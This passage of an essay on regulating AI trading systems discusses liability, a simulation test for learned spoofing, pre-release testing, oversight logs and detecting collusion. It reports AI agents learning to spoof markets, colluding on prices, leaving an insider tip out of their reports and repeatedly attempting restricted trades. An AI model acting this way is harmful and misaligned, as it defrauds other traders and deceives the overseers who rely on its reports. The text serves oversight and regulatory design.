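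Another option is to make negligent or reckless deployment an offence. The SEC can already bring some fraud cases on proof of negligence, but the relevant provisions concern sales of securities and mainly protect buyers, while the fund's algorithm cheated sellers. A general rule against negligent deployment would close that gap. It would also become easier to enforce as evidence accumulates, because after experiments like Byrd's, a firm that rewards a learning algorithm only for profit can hardly claim that spoofing was unforeseeable.

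Strict liability would give firms that can afford the loss a better incentive to prevent violations, but a court would still have to decide which orders were manipulative. Without some test to replace intent, honest market makers would have reason to worry about being held liable for legitimate orders.

A practical substitute would be to test whether the software's behaviour depends on misleading other traders. The fund could train fresh copies of its algorithm in two simulated markets, one where other traders respond to its sell orders and one where they ignore them. If the copies learn to place and cancel large orders in 88 of 100 runs in the first market and only six in the second, the purpose of the orders is evidently to move the price. A market maker's algorithm, which cancels because prices have changed, should behave much the same in both markets. The test doesn't show what anyone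 at the firm was thinking, and its reliability depends on how realistic the simulation is. It also wouldn't work for a rented model that the firm can't retrain.

The same test could be compulsory before release. EU rules already require firms to test that an algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, so a test for manipulation would be a fairly small addition. Tsaknaki and colleagues' results suggest testing at several levels of volatility, because an algorithm that manipulates calmer markets could pass a test run only in very volatile conditions. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, expects AI to push the law in this direction, from punishing individuals for manipulation towards setting rules in advance.

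The best combination is probably a duty to test, civil liability for firms based on the effects of their systems, and criminal penalties only for people who knew or were reckless. The EU and UK already have something close to this. The US would need new legislation for much of it, and none of it would deal well with collusion that involves no misleading orders.

### What an officer, a log and an escalation rule would add

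| Conduct | Named officer | Decision log | Escalation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing that software learned | Can require a manipulation test, but may miss a pattern that appears only in live trading | Shows the orders, the cancellations and what the firm rewarded, but not a purpose | Can prevent a repeat, but not the first day's harm |
| Collusion through prices | Can ask whether rivals use the same supplier, but can't inspect their models | Shows cautious orders that each look sensible | Has no unusual order to act as a trigger |
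| Trading on a tip | Can keep confidential information out of the agent's reach | Shows that the tip reached the agent, even if its report leaves that out | Can hold trades in companies on a restricted list, but misses a tip nobody recognised |

The responsible officer can probably do the most good before the software is released, particularly by deciding what it is rewarded for. To prevent insider trading, a hard block on trading in any company on the firm's restricted list would be safer than relying on the software to report a tip honestly.

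The log should include orders the agent tried to send as well as those that reached the market. *ReguSim* (2026), a test of how well AI agents follow financial rules, separates the two. An agent that tries to buy a restricted share 40 times and fails each time has a clean trading record, but its officer needs to know about the attempts. An escalation rule could send the first attempt to compliance.

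Ren and colleagues point out that no single firm's records can reveal collusion, and that reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either. In one experiment they describe, the model whose reasoning was most faithful still kept prices above the competitive level. Exchanges and regulators can compare orders across firms, and they could look for the pattern Dou and colleagues found, in which rivals all trade cautiously until the price moves unusually, then all trade aggressively for a period or two.
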